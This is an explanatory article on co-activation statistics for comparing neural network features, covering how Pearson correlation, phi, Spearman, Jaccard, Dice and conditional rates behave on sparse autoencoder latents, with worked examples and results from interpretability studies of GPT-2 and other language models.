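# Co-activation statistics as a measure of how related two neural network features are

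## What does it mean to compare two features by the contexts in which they fire?

Co-activation statistics measure how much two units inside a neural network respond to the same inputs. A researcher runs a large body of text or a set of images through the network, records how active each unit is on each input, and compares the two units' records. Three common scores are the Pearson correlation of the activations, the Jaccard overlap of the sets of inputs on which the units fire, and the overlap between the inputs that activate each unit most strongly. Most of the evidence about these scores comes from language models.

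### Activations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers for every token. A neuron is one position in this list, and its activation on a token is the number at that position.

The text that strongly activates a neuron often has no common theme, which makes it hard to tell what the neuron stands for. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examines a small language model with 512 neurons in the layer of interest and describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

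A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, so each property gets its own combination of neurons and each neuron takes part in many properties. But superposition can't explain every case. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, polysemantic neurons also appear without any crowding, when the directions that represent the properties are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues also give a toy case in which training favours a neuron that fires on more than one property, because this lowers the loss. In their example, there are four equally common properties that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the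 neuron fires on only one property, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first in order to get cleaner units. It learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

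Here $x$ is the list of activations at one token and $b$ is a constant offset. Each unit $i$ of the dictionary is called a latent. It has a fixed vector $d_i$, called its decoder direction, and an activation $f_i(x)$, which is zero or positive and sets how much of $d_i$ to add. In the basic design, the SAE's encoder computes $f_i(x)$ by taking a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, adding a bias and replacing negative results with zero. The training objective penalises both reconstruction error and the total size of the activations. The second penalty pushes most activations to exactly zero on any given token.

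Latents are usually easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of the same 512 neurons. One latent in their 4,096-latent dictionary fires mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is active.

The word "feature" has more than one meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves it for a structure in the network's activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. For co-activation statistics, a feature only has to be a unit (a neuron or a latent) whose activation can be measured for every input, whether or not it corresponds to a concept.

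### What a latent writes and when it fires

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent as an activation function paired with a decoder direction. Two latents can therefore be compared by whether they write the same thing into the model, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They can also be compared by whether they are active on the same inputs.

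Two features can be compared by their weights alone, but comparing them by the contexts in which they fire also requires a corpus, and the result can change with the corpus. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared five SAEs of one tiny model by activation patterns, the average discrepancy between the SAEs was about 2.6% larger on stories about families than on stories about animals, even though the SAEs themselves did not change.

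Comparing two latents by their directions and comparing them by when they fire can give different answers, as Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two constructions. Suppose the model's activation always points along one direction $g$ with varying strength $z$. An SAE can reconstruct it perfectly with two latents that both write $g$, where one fires when $z$ is at most 2 and the other when $z$ is above 2. Their directions are identical, but they never fire together. Now suppose the activation is always $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. Two latents with activation $z$, one writing $g_1$ and the other $g_2$, also reconstruct this perfectly. They fire on exactly the same inputs even though their directions are perpendicular.

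The first situation occurs in real dictionaries. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe two latents from an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, a small open research model. One fires in definite-article contexts (*the*), the other in possessive ones (*whose*, *'s*). The cosine between their decoder directions is 0.74, which is high for vectors with hundreds of entries. In the evaluation sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. The similarity between the directions also corresponds to similar effects on the model's output. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model at positions where both latents were inactive, both additions tended to raise the probability of the same chosen token, and the resulting changes in the output were nearly parallel.

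This pair is not an isolated case, since Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of pairs with closely aligned decoder directions fire at largely separate positions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an SAE whose encoder picks latents one after another. According to the paper, such a dictionary can contain closely aligned directions as long as their latents do not activate on the same input.

A researcher who compares only directions can therefore be badly wrong about when a latent fires. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known and matched latents to those features by cosine similarity. In a deliberately poor SAE, up to 77% of the features matched at 0.90 or higher were paired with a latent that never fired when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE the share was 9%, including some pairs with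 a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1.

### Why compare firing at all

Perhaps the simplest reason to compare features this way is to find duplicates, since an SAE sometimes learns several latents for what looks like one concept. The standard check is the cosine similarity between decoder directions, but Barez and colleagues suggest co-activation as complementary evidence because duplicated latents tend to activate together. The article and possessive latents above would look redundant by cosine similarity but not by co-activation.

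Comparing contexts can also show which latents in one dictionary have a counterpart in another. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining an SAE from a different random seed often preserves fewer than half of its latents. If the underlying language models also differ, the decoder directions lie in different spaces and the cosine between them has no clear meaning, but the latents' activations can still be compared on the same text. Bricken and colleagues did this to find a counterpart to an Arabic-script latent in a separately trained model. They searched for the latent whose activations correlated best with those of the first over about 41 million tokens, and the best match had a correlation of 0.91.

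Researchers can also use firing records to sort thousands of latents into groups without inspecting any of them. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) clustered the latents of one SAE by how often they fire in the same stretch of text. One of the resulting groups is active mainly on code and mathematics.

Finally, a label can take the place of one of the two features. Someone might read a few examples and decide that a latent means "Arabic script". To test this, they can write a short program that marks the tokens in Unicode's Arabic blocks, then compare those marks with the latent's activations. Bricken and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.74 between such a program's output and the latent. In a random sample of text, the latent failed to fire on five instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", and a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places.

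### Contexts, thresholds and firing sets

The first choice in counting joint firings is the context, the unit of input within which two features count as firing together. It may be a single token, a block of tokens, a whole document or an image. For the grouping just described, Li and colleagues used blocks of 256 tokens, with at most four blocks from each of 50,000 documents, because they wanted to find latents that fire in the same kind of document, whether or not they fire on the same word.

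Counting by token or by block can give opposite answers for the same pair. The models that Bricken and colleagues studied often split an Arabic character into two tokens. Their main Arabic latent typically fires on the second token, and another latent fires on the first. The two latents will therefore appear to fire together rarely within such characters if we count by token, but often if we count by block.

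The other choice is the activation threshold above which a feature counts as firing. Zero is the natural candidate for SAE latents, since most of their activations are exactly zero, but weak activations tend to match a latent's interpretation less reliably. Only 25% of the tokens that barely activate the Arabic latent are Arabic, compared with 98% of those with an activation above 5. Li and colleagues set their threshold at 1.

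During training, a BatchTopK SAE keeps only the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. Counts made this way would not be reproducible. *MetaSAEs* (2026) instead gives each latent its own fixed threshold, chosen on 5 million tokens so that the latent fires about as often as it did under the batch rule.

Once both choices are made, each feature has a firing set, the set of contexts where its activation exceeds the threshold. Its firing rate is the share of all contexts in this set. Firing rates vary widely, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense when it is active on more than 10% of tokens. At the other end, 292 of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary with the Arabic latent fired on fewer than one token in a million, and another 168 never fired in 100 million tokens.

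### The two-by-two table

Take $N$ contexts and two features, $i$ and $j$. Feature $i$ fires in $n_i$ of the contexts and feature $j$ in $n_j$. The joint count $n_{ij}$ is the number of contexts in which both fire. Every context then falls into one of four cells:

| | $j$ fires | $j$ does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$i$ fires** | $n_{ij}$ | $n_i - n_{ij}$ | $n_i$ |
| **$i$ does not fire** | $n_j - n_{ij}$ | $N - n_i - n_j + n_{ij}$ | $N - n_i$ |
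| **Total** | $n_j$ | $N - n_j$ | $N$ |

The firing rates are $p = n_i/N$ and $q = n_j/N$. The four numbers $N$, $n_i$, $n_j$ and $n_{ij}$ determine the whole table, so any score that uses only whether each feature fired is a function of them. One such score is the conditional rate $n_{ij}/n_i$, which can be read from the top row and is the share of feature $i$'s contexts in which $j$ also fires. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses essentially this rate. It is asymmetric, since dividing by $n_j$ instead gives a different number unless the two features fire equally often.

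The table omits how strongly each feature fired, so Pearson correlation on raw activations and the comparison of top-activating examples must be computed from the activations themselves.

### What chance alone would give

A joint count means little until one knows what to expect from two features that have nothing to do with each other. The usual baseline is statistical independence: knowing that $i$ fires in a context leaves the probability that $j$ fires there unchanged, at $q$. Since $i$ fires with probability $p$, the probability that both fire is $p \times q$. Adding this up over $N$ contexts gives the expected joint count:

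$$E[n_{ij}] = Npq = \frac{n_i n_j}{N}$$

A shuffling argument gives the same formula. Suppose feature $i$'s firings stay fixed and the $n_j$ firings of $j$ are scattered at random over the $N$ contexts. Each of $i$'s $n_i$ contexts then has probability $n_j/N$ of receiving a firing of $j$, so the expected number of shared contexts is $n_i n_j/N$. This expectation holds even when contexts are dependent, as neighbouring tokens are, but the dependence does affect how much an actual count is likely to differ from its expected value.

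Suppose $N$ is 1,000,000 tokens, each feature fires on 1,000 of them, and both fire on 500. Both rates are 0.001, so the expected joint count is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1.

| Cell | Observed | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 500 | 1 |
| Only $i$ fires | 500 | 999 |
| Only $j$ fires | 500 | 999 |
| Neither fires | 998,500 | 998,001 |

Feature $j$ fires on half of $i$'s tokens but on only one in a thousand tokens overall, so the pair fires together 500 times as often as expected by chance. A cruder measure, the share of tokens on which the two features agree (both on or both off), barely reflects this relationship. The two features agree on 99.9% of tokens, and independent features with the same rates would agree on 99.8%, because nearly all of the agreement comes from tokens on which neither fires.

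The expected count grows with the product of the two firing rates, so the same 500 joint firings can mean the opposite for other features. If two dense latents each fire on 10% of the million tokens, we would expect them to coincide 10,000 times by chance, so 500 joint firings would suggest that they tend not to fire together.

Zhang and Wang's article and possessive latents fire together at only 7 of the 366 positions where at least one of them fires. If the latents were independent, the expected joint count would be 316 × 57 / $N$, or about 18,000 divided by the number of token positions. This is below 7 for any sample of more than about 2,600 positions, so on a sample that large the two latents fire together more often than independent features would, despite their small overlap.

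## What does Pearson correlation of activations measure?

Pearson correlation uses the activation strengths that the two-by-two table leaves out. It measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely the activations of two features follow a straight-line relationship across all contexts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) also uses it to compare neurons in two models, correlating their activations over every aligned position in a set of texts or images.

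### The formula on sparse activations

Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the activations of the two features in context $t$, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ over all $N$ contexts. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t x_t y_t - \bar{x}\,\bar{y}}{\sigma_x \sigma_y}, \qquad \sigma_x^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t x_t^2 - \bar{x}^2$$

and $\sigma_y$ has the same form as $\sigma_x$.

For SAE latents, a context adds to the sum of products only if both features fire in it. It adds the product of the two strengths, so a context where both fire at strength 10 counts 100 times as much as one where both fire at strength 1. The term $\bar{x}\,\bar{y}$ is the average product we would expect if the features were independent, just as $n_i n_j/N$ is the joint count we would expect.

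Contexts where only one feature fires add nothing to the sum of products but add to that feature's sum of squares, which makes the denominator larger and usually lowers the correlation. Contexts where neither fires add nothing to any of the sums and matter only through $N$. If two features never fire together, the numerator is $-\bar{x}\,\bar{y}$, which is tiny for rare features, so their correlation is just below zero rather than close to −1.

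Dividing by the standard deviations removes the effect of each feature's scale. If all of a latent's activations become ten times larger, its correlations stay the same.

### Centred and uncentred versions

Some researchers skip the subtraction of the averages and compute

$$c = \frac{\sum_t x_t y_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t x_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t y_t^2}}$$

Pearson correlation is the cosine of the angle between two features' activation records after subtracting each record's average, as *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) points out. This is a different angle from the one between the features' decoder directions. Suvorikova and colleagues measure activation similarity with the cosine without subtracting the averages, which lies between 0 and 1 for non-negative activations.

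The two versions nearly coincide when firing is rare. Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, derive the exact relation between them, which can be written as

$$r = \frac{c - \sqrt{\alpha\beta}}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\left(\sum_t x_t\right)^2}{N\sum_t x_t^2}$$

with $\beta$ defined in the same way for $y$. Suppose a feature fires in a share $p$ of contexts, and its strengths there have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Then $\sum_t x_t = Npm$ and $\sum_t x_t^2 = Np(m^2+s^2)$, which gives

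$$\alpha = p\,\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2} \le p$$

The features' firing rates limit how much centring the activations can change their cosine similarity. If two features each fire on one token in a thousand, centring subtracts at most 0.001 from the cosine and then divides the result by at least 0.999.

The difference between correlation and cosine matters for dense features. Two independent features that fire at constant strength on 10% of tokens have a cosine of 0.1 and a correlation of 0. Egghe and Leydesdorff used data of similar density, recording which of 279 papers cited each of 24 researchers. Each researcher was cited by between 6% and 23% of the papers, and a correlation of zero corresponded to a cosine from about 0.07 to 0.22, depending on the pair.

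### From activations to fired or not fired

Now replace every activation above the threshold with 1 and every other activation with 0. The sum of $x_t$ becomes $n_i$. So does the sum of squares, since $1^2 = 1$, and the sum of products becomes the joint count $n_{ij}$. Pearson's formula then reduces to the phi coefficient:

$$\varphi = \frac{N n_{ij} - n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i (N-n_i)\, n_j (N-n_j)}}$$

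In the earlier example, two features each fire on 1,000 of a million tokens and fire together on 500. Their phi is 0.4995, almost the same as the share of each feature's tokens on which the other also fires. This match depends on the features having equal firing rates, because unequal rates limit how high phi can go.

### Computing it over millions of tokens

A program can compute correlations by keeping running totals as it reads the text and discarding each batch of activations afterwards. The formula needs only $N$, the sum and sum of squares of each feature's activations, and the sum of products for each pair of features.

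*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses this method to compare neurons in separately trained models over 100 million tokens. One of the models, GPT-2 medium, has 98,304 neurons, so the activations of two copies over that text would come to about 20 trillion numbers. The running totals consist of four lists with one entry per neuron and a table with one entry for every pair of neurons across the two models, which is just under 10 billion entries however long the text is.

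### A shared firing set with unrelated strengths

Because the score combines when features fire with how strongly they fire, it can be low for features with identical firing sets. Suppose two features fire in exactly the same contexts, a share $p$ of the total, but the strength of one is independent of the strength of the other. Both strengths have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The average product over all contexts is $pm^2$, the product of the averages is $p^2m^2$, and each variance is $p(m^2+s^2) - p^2m^2$. Therefore

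$$r = \frac{pm^2 - p^2m^2}{p(m^2+s^2) - p^2m^2} = \frac{(1-p)\,m^2}{m^2+s^2-pm^2} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}$$

as $p$ approaches zero. In an exponential distribution, where weak activations are common and strong ones increasingly rare, the standard deviation equals the mean and the limit is 1/2. At a firing rate of 0.001 the correlation is 0.4997. The Jaccard overlap, which is the joint count divided by the number of contexts where at least one feature fires, is 1.

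Exponential strengths are an idealisation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that a latent's activations often cluster around several values, especially in early layers. The limit exists for any distribution with a finite mean and standard deviation, but its value depends heavily on the distribution. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, draws each feature's strengths from a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation and sets negative values to zero. If the standard deviation is a quarter of the mean, two features with the same firing set and unrelated strengths have a correlation of 16/17, or 0.94, so a correlation that high does not prove that the strengths agree.

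In all of these cases the correlation comes entirely from the zeros. If we kept only the contexts where both features fire, it would be 0. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) train one dictionary for four language models, then correlate each latent's activations in one model with its activations in another. They keep the zeros on purpose, because they count a latent firing in one model but not in another as a real disagreement.

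Their results also suggest how much firing together can contribute to the correlation. When the four models vote jointly on which latents to activate, they fire together by construction, and the median correlation is 0.901. When each model chooses alone, the median is 0.785. For SPARC, an earlier design that they tested in the same way, the median falls from 0.937 to 0.000. Part of this drop occurs because the two medians cover different sets of latents, with 7,194 in the first and 31,812 in the second.

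### A few strong contexts

The opposite can also happen. In a corpus of a million tokens, let two features each fire at strength 100 on the same 10 tokens. Each also fires at strength 1 on 990 other tokens, where the partner is silent. The sum of products is 10 × 100 × 100 = 100,000, and each sum of squares is 100,000 + 990 = 100,990. Centring subtracts only about 4 from each of these numbers, so

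$$r \approx \frac{99{,}996}{100{,}986} \approx 0.99$$

The two features share 10 of the 1,990 tokens on which either fires, a Jaccard overlap of 0.005. Those ten tokens make up 1% of the tokens each feature fires on but 99% of its sum of squares. Without them, the correlation would be about −0.001.

| Pair | Pearson | Phi | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same firing set, independent exponential strengths | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
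| Ten strong tokens shared, 990 weak tokens each apart | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

The 0.99 correlation for the second pair may be misleading, depending on what the weak activations are. The Arabic latent's weak activations were mostly on text that wasn't Arabic. If the 990 weak tokens are similar noise, it is appropriate that they have little effect on the Pearson correlation. If they reflect two separate uses of the features, the correlation misses nearly everything the features do.

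### Ranks and ties at zero

Spearman correlation is a common way to limit the influence of extreme values. It replaces each activation with its rank and applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. If the highest activation is 100, it counts as one place above the next highest, however large the gap. Spearman correlation also suits features whose activations rise together but not in a straight line. It works best for units whose activations rarely tie, such as GPT-2's neurons. Their activation function mostly produces small non-zero values where an SAE would produce exact zeros.

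For SAE latents, the ties at zero remove most of the benefit of using ranks. In the example with ten strong tokens, each feature is silent on 999,000 tokens, which all get the same average rank of about 499,500. Every token on which it fires ranks above 999,000. Going from strength 1 to strength 100 raises a token's rank by about 500 places on average, while going from silence to firing raises it by about half a million. Spearman correlation is therefore 0.009, the same as phi. For the pair with identical firing sets and unrelated strengths, it is almost exactly 1. On features this sparse, Spearman correlation over all contexts captures little more than whether each feature fired. To compare strengths, it is better to rank only the contexts where both features fire and to report the overlap of the firing sets separately.

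Ties also reduce the range of some rank measures. Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, study a version of Spearman's measure based on how often two variables place observations in the same order. Ties count as neither agreement nor disagreement. They prove that its maximum is $1 - z^3$, where $z$ is the share of zeros in whichever variable has more of them. If half the values are zero, the maximum is 0.875. If 99.9% are zero, it is 0.003, so a score near zero could be the highest possible. Applying Pearson's formula to tied ranks avoids this when the two firing rates are equal, because the ties also shrink the denominator. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) derives bounds for counts, which would apply if a researcher recorded how many times a feature fired in each document.

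### Following latents through GPT-2 small

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) used Pearson correlation to trace latents from one layer of a language model to the next. The team studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using existing SAEs with 24,576 latents at each layer. The SAEs read the residual stream, the sum to which each layer adds its output. The team ran 10 million tokens through the model and correlated every latent with every latent in the following layer, about 600 million pairs for each of the 11 pairs of adjacent layers. They computed the correlations from running totals, and a check on 100 million tokens gave very similar scores.

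Balcells and colleagues count a latent as passed through if it correlates at 0.95 or more with at least one latent in the next layer. A latent with no such match in the next layer disappears, and one with no such match in the previous layer is new. More than half of the latents disappear or are new at each layer, rising to about 80% in the later layers. The rest have a near-copy in an adjacent layer, probably because the residual stream carries some information forward unchanged.

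One chain of near-copies concerns panic. It has one latent in each of the first six layers, and each latent correlates with the next at between 0.96 and 0.99. The latents' labels vary more than one would expect from such high correlations. One is about the word "panic", another about "feelings of fear or distress" and a third about "a sense of urgency or crisis". The labels come from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, and GPT-3.5 generated them from the tokens that activate each latent most.

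The first and last latents in a chain can be less correlated than neighbouring ones, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle and the angles between neighbours can add up. The five steps from layer 0 to layer 5 have correlations of 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, which correspond to angles totalling about 50 degrees. The correlation between the first and last latents could therefore be as low as 0.64.

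Balcells and colleagues also sampled pairs of latents at different levels of correlation and listed their labels. Here are some of the 20 pairs, with the labels abridged:

| Pearson | Label in the earlier layer | Label in the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Rebranding or marketing strategies | Being interested in something |
| 0.21 | Technology-related terms | Digital technologies, tools and platforms |
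| 0.43 | Credits for sources | News sources or citations |
| 0.71 | The surname "Mul" | The city of Varanasi |
| 0.76 | Technical terms and jargon | Musical instruments and genres |
| 0.82 | Long number sequences | Phone numbers |
| 0.98 | People's names | The name "Don" |
| 0.99 | Development, including personal development | Personal or professional growth |

Labels tend to be more similar at higher correlations, but there are exceptions. The two technology latents look closely related but have a correlation of 0.21, while the "Mul" and Varanasi latents look unrelated but have a correlation of 0.71.

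When a highly correlated pair has unrelated labels, one of the labels may be wrong. Balcells and colleagues looked at the top-activating tokens for some pairs with correlations above 0.99 and found this in many cases. GPT-3.5 had labelled one latent as responding to a geographical location, but it fires on the letters "ria". Its partner in the next layer had the correct label. Another latent, labelled as padding or cushioning, fires on the words "pad" and "pads". A strong correlation can therefore help to find bad labels. At a correlation of 0.71, it is also possible that two otherwise different latents both activate very strongly on a few of the same tokens. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

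### Where to set the cut-off

The share of latents passed through depends heavily on the cut-off of 0.95, which an experimenter chose partly by using the labels. The experimenter looked at random pairs with correlations near 0.5, judged from the labels whether the two latents meant the same thing, and moved the cut-off up or down until the range was narrow. If wrong labels made some equivalent latents look different, this procedure would have set the cut-off too high and made too many latents seem to disappear.

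A later result also suggests that 0.95 is a strict threshold. Ognev and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same activations of one Qwen3 model from different random seeds. When they matched each latent with its best counterpart in the other SAE, the median correlation was 0.77. Across different models, the medians were about 0.43 to 0.45. Balcells and colleagues also trained each layer's SAE separately, so a latent with no partner above 0.95 may still have a recognisable counterpart. They looked for the missing latents in the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE failed to reconstruct, and saw no sign of them. They suggest that these latents may have split or merged.

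Other studies use lower cut-offs. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows latents through a model's training and accepts a match at an activation similarity of 0.5. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) requires a Pearson correlation of 0.7 when comparing SAEs of different sizes. The study used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 59.7% of latents for one model and 66.4% for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs.

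A result from Suvorikova and colleagues helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose a latent in one SAE is split into several latents in another, each with exactly the original's activation on its own subset of the contexts and zero activation elsewhere. The uncentred similarity between the original and one of the parts is the square root of the fraction of the original's total squared activation that falls within that part. For rare features, the Pearson correlation is almost the same. A part with half of the squared activation therefore scores about 0.71, enough to count as a match at a cut-off of 0.7. A cut-off of 0.5 requires only a quarter of the squared activation, and 0.95 requires about 90%.

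The choice of cut-off may partly explain why studies disagree about how much features change between layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Balagansky and colleagues that most residual-stream features stay relatively unchanged. It also describes matching features using SAE weights instead of activations.

No cut-off on pairwise scores can capture a latent that depends on two others jointly. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) therefore score triples in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. Each triple has two source latents, one from the residual stream and one from the update that the next layer adds, and a target latent in the result. The score is the target's average activation when both sources fire, minus its average when the first fires, minus its average when the second fires,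 plus its overall average, all divided by its standard deviation. It is large when the target responds to the combination more than the two separate averages would predict.

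## What does Jaccard overlap of firing sets measure?

Jaccard overlap ignores how strongly two features fire and compares only their firing sets. It takes the contexts in which at least one of the features fires and gives the share of them in which both do:

$$J = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}$$

The denominator subtracts the joint count because $n_i + n_j$ counts the shared contexts twice. The score is 0 if the features never fire together and 1 if their firing sets are identical. The two features in the earlier example, which each fire on 1,000 tokens and share 500, have a score of 500/1,500, or one third. If two features fire equally often and share a fraction $s$ of their contexts, then $J = s/(2-s)$. For such features, a Jaccard overlap of 0.5 means that each shares two thirds of its contexts with the other.

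If neither feature ever fires, the formula gives 0/0. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) suggests a value of 1 for this case but removes silent neurons before comparing the rest. Removing them is also sensible for SAEs, because a dictionary may have hundreds of latents that never fire, and a value of 1 would make them all look like duplicates.

### Leaving out joint silence

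The formula leaves out the number of contexts in which neither feature fires. Ecologists, who use similar scores to compare the species at different sites, have a reason for this omission. *Measuring β‐diversity with species abundance data* describes an argument by Legendre and De Cáceres that two sites do not resemble each other just because the same species is missing from both.

Joint absence is common in ecology and even more common in SAEs. *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* reports that a median of 77% of sites contain neither of the two bacterial species in a pair. In the example above, both features are inactive on 99.85% of the million tokens.

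Jaccard overlap ignores tokens on which neither feature fires, so it does not depend on how much irrelevant text the corpus contains. Suppose two latents each fire on 100,000 of a million tokens of English prose and share 50,000. Their Jaccard overlap is one third and their phi coefficient is 0.44. If we add nine million tokens of computer code on which neither latent fires, phi rises to 0.49 but Jaccard stays the same. For rare features, phi hardly changes either. However, the Jaccard overlap expected by chance depends on the corpus size $N$, so a Jaccard value alone does not show whether two features fire together more often than chance.

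### Leaving out strength

Two features with the same firing set have a Jaccard overlap of 1 even if their strengths move in opposite directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) arrange latents from image models into groups with a general parent and more specific children, such as tennis and tennis rackets. For every type of sparse autoencoder they scored, they found many groups in which the parent's activation tended to fall as its children's activations rose. This fall doesn't change the parent's firing set as long as the parent's activation stays above the threshold.

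A weighted version of Jaccard takes the smaller of the two activations in each context, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger ones. Like Pearson correlation, it mixes timing with strength. The earlier pair with identical firing sets and unrelated exponential strengths scores 0.33 instead of 1, and the pair that shares only ten strong tokens scores 0.34 instead of 0.005. Two pairs at opposite ends of the ordinary Jaccard scale therefore get nearly the same weighted score. The weighted score also depends on the units. If one latent's activation is always ten times the other's, they score only 0.1 unless the researcher rescales them first.

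### Dice overlap and Jaccard distance

The Dice coefficient divides the joint count by the average size of the two firing sets:

$$D = \frac{2n_{ij}}{n_i+n_j} = \frac{2J}{1+J}, \qquad J = \frac{D}{2-D}$$

Since $D$ always rises when $J$ rises, both scores rank pairs of features in the same order. Their values differ, so a cut-off of 0.5 on Jaccard corresponds to 0.67 on Dice. Groups of pairs can also rank differently by average Jaccard than by average Dice. Suppose one group contains two pairs with Jaccard overlaps of 0 and 1, and another contains two pairs at 0.45. The first group has the higher average Jaccard (0.5 against 0.45), but the second has the higher average Dice (0.62 against 0.5).

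One mathematical advantage of Jaccard is that $1-J$ behaves like an ordinary distance, in that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If A and B have an overlap of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have an overlap of at least 0.8. One minus the Dice coefficient can break this rule. For example, if one feature fires only in context 1, another only in context 2 and a third in both, then the first two are at a Dice distance of 1 from each other, but each is only 1/3 from the third.

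Kutomanov uses Jaccard distance to match the neurons of two layers. Comparing every pair in a layer of 2,048 neurons over two million inputs would take about eight trillion operations, so Kutomanov estimates the distances with MinHash, which puts the inputs in a random order and records the first input that activates each neuron. The probability that two neurons have the same first input equals their Jaccard overlap, because each input that activates at least one of them is equally likely to come first, and the neurons share a first input only if that input activates both.

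The share of matches across many random orders is an estimate of $J$. Kutomanov proves that with $K$ orders, the estimates rank two pairs of neurons correctly with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-K\delta^2/2}$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the pairs' true overlaps. If the difference is 0.1, about 740 orders give at least a 95% chance of ranking the pairs correctly. This shortcut is less necessary for SAEs, because if only 64 latents fire on a token, a program has to update the joint counts of just 2,016 pairs.

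### When one firing set contains the other

Suppose a latent for sport fires on 10,000 tokens and a latent for tennis fires on only 100 of those tokens. Both fire on 100 of the 10,000 tokens where at least one fires, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.01, even though the sport latent fires every time the tennis latent does. Two latents that each fire on 5,050 tokens and share 100 of them also score 0.01.

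The two conditional rates, $n_{ij}/n_i$ and $n_{ij}/n_j$, distinguish these cases. The overlap coefficient, which *Band-based similarity indices for gene expression classification and clustering* lists as the Simpson coefficient, divides the joint count by the size of the smaller firing set, so it equals the larger of the two rates.

| | Sport and tennis | Two latents with a small overlap |
|---|---|---|
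| Tokens on which the first fires | 10,000 | 5,050 |
| Tokens on which the second fires | 100 | 5,050 |
| Tokens on which both fire | 100 | 100 |
| Jaccard | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Dice | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Share of the first's tokens on which the second also fires | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Share of the second's tokens on which the first also fires | 1 | 0.02 |
| Overlap coefficient | 1 | 0.02 |

If we write $a$ and $b$ for the two conditional rates, then

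$$\frac{1}{J} = \frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} - 1$$

Jaccard can't exceed the smaller of the two rates, so a high value means both rates are high, but one rate can also be high when Jaccard is low. Jaccard is symmetric in $a$ and $b$, so it can't show which feature is more general. The overlap coefficient can show that one set contains the other, but not which set contains which. The two rates together are therefore more informative than any single score computed from them.

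Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom chose Jaccard for finding clusters of latents partly because it plays down cases in which one latent's firing set contains the other's. This makes sense when some latents fire on a large share of all tokens, since their firing sets will contain those of many unrelated rare latents. A latent that fires only once has an overlap coefficient of 1 with every latent active on that token. Grandien and colleagues met a similar problem when they used conditional rates to find parent latents. They removed any latent that had at least 5% of the dictionary as its children, because these were often noisy, always-active latents with no real meaning.

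### Conditional rates as approximate logic

Balcells and colleagues, who compared latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, call the two conditional rates sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is how often the later latent fires when the earlier one does, and necessity is how often the earlier latent fires when the later one does. The names come from logic. If necessity is 0.99, for example, the later latent almost never fires without the earlier one.

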